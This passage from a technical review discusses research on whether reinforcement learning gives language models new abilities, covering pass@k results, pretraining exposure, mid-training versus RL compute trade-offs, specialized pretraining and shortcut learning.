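Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model that could search for documents. They tested it on questions that need two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts at each question, the trained model solved 81 of 100 and the original solved 77. The trained model gained five questions that the original had missed and lost one that the original had solved. This is weak evidence of new ability, because the model also gained three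 and lost three on mathematics problems, which were not part of the training. Reinforcement learning differed more clearly from fine-tuning on expert examples of the same 200 training problems. The fine-tuned model solved only 73 questions, missing nine that the reinforcement-trained model solved and solving only one that it missed.

The timing of reinforcement learning may also matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied it to unfinished versions of a 1-billion-parameter model. According to Qu, this could improve results both with one attempt and with many, while fine-tuning the model first led mostly to sharpening. But Yue and colleagues also skipped fine-tuning in their mathematics experiments, so the order of training stages can't explain the whole disagreement.

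### A corpus with known contents

Most of these studies used existing models, whose pretraining data the researchers could not control. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this by training models with 100 million parameters entirely on artificial word problems. They measured a problem's depth by the number of arithmetic operations it requires, and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

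Researchers pretrained a model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning with about 200,000 problems whose number of operations fell in one of four ranges.

| Operations in the test problems | Base model with 128 attempts | Effect of reinforcement learning on pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | solved nearly all | no gain from any training range |
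| 11–14 | solved some | gain after training on 11–14 |
| 15–20 | solved almost none | gain after training on 11–14 |

The largest gain was 42 points. Rewards hardly rose when the training problems were too easy (7–10 operations) or too hard (17–20), as the formula for the advantage would predict.

The gain on problems with 15–20 operations is good evidence of new ability, because the base model almost never solved them and the training problems were shorter. Zhang, Neubig and Yue suggest that Yue and colleagues found no such gains because pretraining already covers standard mathematics and code well. On problems with 2–10 operations, for example, pass@128 was already close to 100% and had almost no room to rise. A ceiling like this can explain why scores didn't improve, but not why Yue and colleagues found that scores with many attempts fell.

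### How much exposure is enough?

The same team then tested transfer to a rare setting. Most of the pretraining problems were about animals in zoos and had 2 to 20 operations. A small share were about teachers and schools and had only two operations. During reinforcement learning, half the problems came from each setting, with up to 20 operations.

Reinforcement learning failed to teach the model to solve longer school problems when school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, but it succeeded when they made up 1%, even on problems with 20 operations. Pretraining on only the simplest school problems was enough for the model to apply methods it had learned from zoo problems.

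The 1% figure isn't a general threshold, because the variety of the rare examples mattered as well as their share. In another experiment, school problems were again only 0.1% of the pretraining data but ranged from 2 to 20 operations. This time the model transferred its skills well, even when reinforcement learning included no school problems.

It is also unclear whether exposure should be measured as a percentage or an absolute amount. One percent of this corpus is about 100 million tokens, but one percent of a 22-trillion-token corpus, like the one used for most K2-Horizon models, is 220 billion, nearly three times all the German text the K2-Horizon team prepared. Large models probably need a much smaller share, since Huang and colleagues found that they learn more from the same number of rare examples. A model trained only on zoo problems may also not have learned what words like "school"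 mean, whereas web text includes them in many other contexts. The experiment is convincing evidence that some exposure can make reinforcement learning work, but its percentages are a poor guide to how much exposure a frontier model needs.

### Training between the two stages

Developers can also add coverage through mid-training, which continues next-token prediction on a narrower selection of text before post-training begins. Zhang, Neubig and Yue compared mid-training with reinforcement learning using equal amounts of compute. They estimated that each token takes about 5/3 as much compute in reinforcement learning as in mid-training, because the model must first generate the answers it learns from, and a reference copy of the model must also process them. By their estimate, mid-training on a billion tokens takes about as much compute as reinforcement learning on 50,000 problems with six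 answers each.

Mid-training and reinforcement learning both used mainly problems with 11–14 operations. On problems of that depth, spending most of the budget on mid-training and a little on reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1. On problems with 15–20 operations, a mixture of the two beat reinforcement learning alone by up to 10.8 points, and spending 80% of the budget on reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1. But with larger budgets, reinforcement learning alone had the best pass@128 on these problems. Mid-training seems most useful when a model has too few successes to learn from and too little computing time to find more.

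### Predicting what post-training can do

Qu proposes measuring two things before reinforcement learning starts. Full-solution support is the chance that at least one complete solution appears in a feasible number of samples, which Qu estimates with pass@k. Primitive coverage is the model's accuracy on the task's weakest step when it is told which step to perform, since one unreliable step can spoil the whole solution.

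If both are high, reinforcement learning should make existing solutions more reliable. If the model can do the steps but never combines them, it needs training in combining them. If it can't do the steps, it needs to learn them first.

Qu tested this on three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, using two operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end. Operation G replaces the first digit with the last digit of the sum of that digit and 3. Applying F and then G to 84213 gives 42138 and then 72138. Each problem required two to four operations, including both F and G. The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B, averaged over three training runs.

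| Examples before reinforcement learning | Accuracy on F / G alone | pass@1, before → after | pass@64, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 100% / 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately | 100% / 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, plus 100 combinations | 100% / 100% | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| F and G, plus 300 combinations | 100% / 100% | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |
| F only, plus 300 combinations | 97% / 0% | 0.3% → 17.2% | 3.3% → 37.6% |

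Learning both operations separately was not enough for reinforcement learning to work, but adding a hundred worked combinations was. Gemma 3 improved without those examples, but it could already combine the operations occasionally. After learning F and G separately, it solved none of the test problems in 64 attempts, yet reinforcement learning raised its pass@1 to 47.6%. Qu found that before reinforcement learning, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once. The test had missed these rare successes because it used different problems.

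Primitive coverage was less informative. In the last row of the table, the model failed completely when asked to perform G alone but used it correctly within longer solutions. Qu acknowledges the experiments don't show that measuring individual steps improves predictions beyond measuring full-solution support. For now, the most useful check is to draw many samples on the actual training problems and see whether any succeed.

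A few examples can also help models solve real mathematics problems. For each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Cai and colleagues sampled 256 answers per problem to find problems the model rarely or never solved. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems, then applied reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 on three mathematics tests rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Because the teacher supplied solutions, the gain isn't evidence that reinforcement learning can find the missing methods by itself.

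### Early or late exposure

A company with specialist text usually fine-tunes a finished model on it. In 2026, researchers compared this with specialized pretraining, which mixes the same text into pretraining and then fine-tunes on it. They used about 300 million tokens from each of three fields and pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens. In the specialized runs, the specialist text made up at most 5% of the pretraining tokens, which meant repeating it up to 33 times.

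| Field | Reduction in test loss from early exposure | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
|---|---|---|
| Music notation | 2.0% | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 23% |

A share above 100% means that the smaller model beat the larger one, which was trained on the specialist text only during fine-tuning. This happened only for proofs, although music came close. The larger model gained even more from early exposure than the smaller one did, so size still matters.

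The benefit was smallest for chemistry, which the researchers consider closest to ordinary web text. But which field was closest depended on the standard similarity measure used, so the results from three fields don't establish a pattern. A more controlled test used translation from English to Japanese. As the share of ordinary Japanese text in pretraining fell from 10% to 0.1%, the advantage of including translation examples early rose from about 2% to 5%.

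Including specialist text in pretraining appears to work better mainly because the general text around it protects the model from overfitting, or learning the training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. During fine-tuning on specialist text alone, test loss began to rise after about five passes. During pretraining, the specialist text could be repeated many more times before this happened. A model that had already seen the specialist text in pretraining also lost less general knowledge during fine-tuning, because it had less left to learn. Mixing 10% or 20% general text into fine-tuning helped, but the results were still worse than when specialist text was included in pretraining.

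Adding specialized text early in pretraining can hurt performance when the collection is small. With 3 million or 30 million tokens of music, a long pretraining run repeated the text too often, which reduced the benefit or made the model worse. For the 30-million-token collection, adding the text only during the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining worked better. Pretraining also takes a lot of compute. The researchers estimate that a specialized 1-billion-parameter model requires less total compute than a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter one only after processing about a trillion tokens in deployment.

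### When seeing more teaches the wrong rule

Training can also go wrong because the model reads too much of each example. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, compare two ways to learn a calculation with several nested steps. One model reads the whole written calculation so far, while the other reads only the current subproblem, solves it and passes back the answer. The result concerns how much of each calculation a model reads, not the size of the corpus.

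The theory assumes that a learner chooses the shortest rule that fits all its training examples. If that rule takes b bits to describe and there are n independent examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new examples of the same kind ≤ (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

With a 1,000-bit rule, 100,000 examples and δ = 1%, the error is at most 0.7%. Reading the whole calculation lengthens the correct rule by little more than a constant factor, so it does limited harm on familiar kinds of problems.

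On unfamiliar problems, the shortest rule may be a shortcut. Suppose that rule uses the whole calculation and is shorter than any rule that fits using only the subproblem. Its answers must then depend on the surrounding text, because otherwise it would also fit using the subproblem alone. So when the surrounding text is removed, the rule will get at least one subproblem wrong that it answered correctly within a longer calculation.

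Yang and colleagues produced this failure in small models. In one set of training problems, an intermediate result always equaled the final answer, and both models scored 100% on new problems of the same kind. When the two numbers differed, the model that read everything scored 7.0% and gave the intermediate result 92.7% of the time, while the other model scored 87.3%. Without a planted shortcut, the model that read everything scored 14.2% on calculations 1.5 to 2 times as long as the training limit, and the other scored 99.6%.

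Real training only approximately favors short rules, and hiding the surrounding text would hurt performance on tasks that depend on it. But if a shortcut fits all the training examples, adding more of the same kind won't remove it. The model needs examples in which the shortcut fails. That could be one reason a corpus 100 times as large did not improve performance on two of the grammatical patterns that Renduchintala and Bhatia studied, while targeted examples did.
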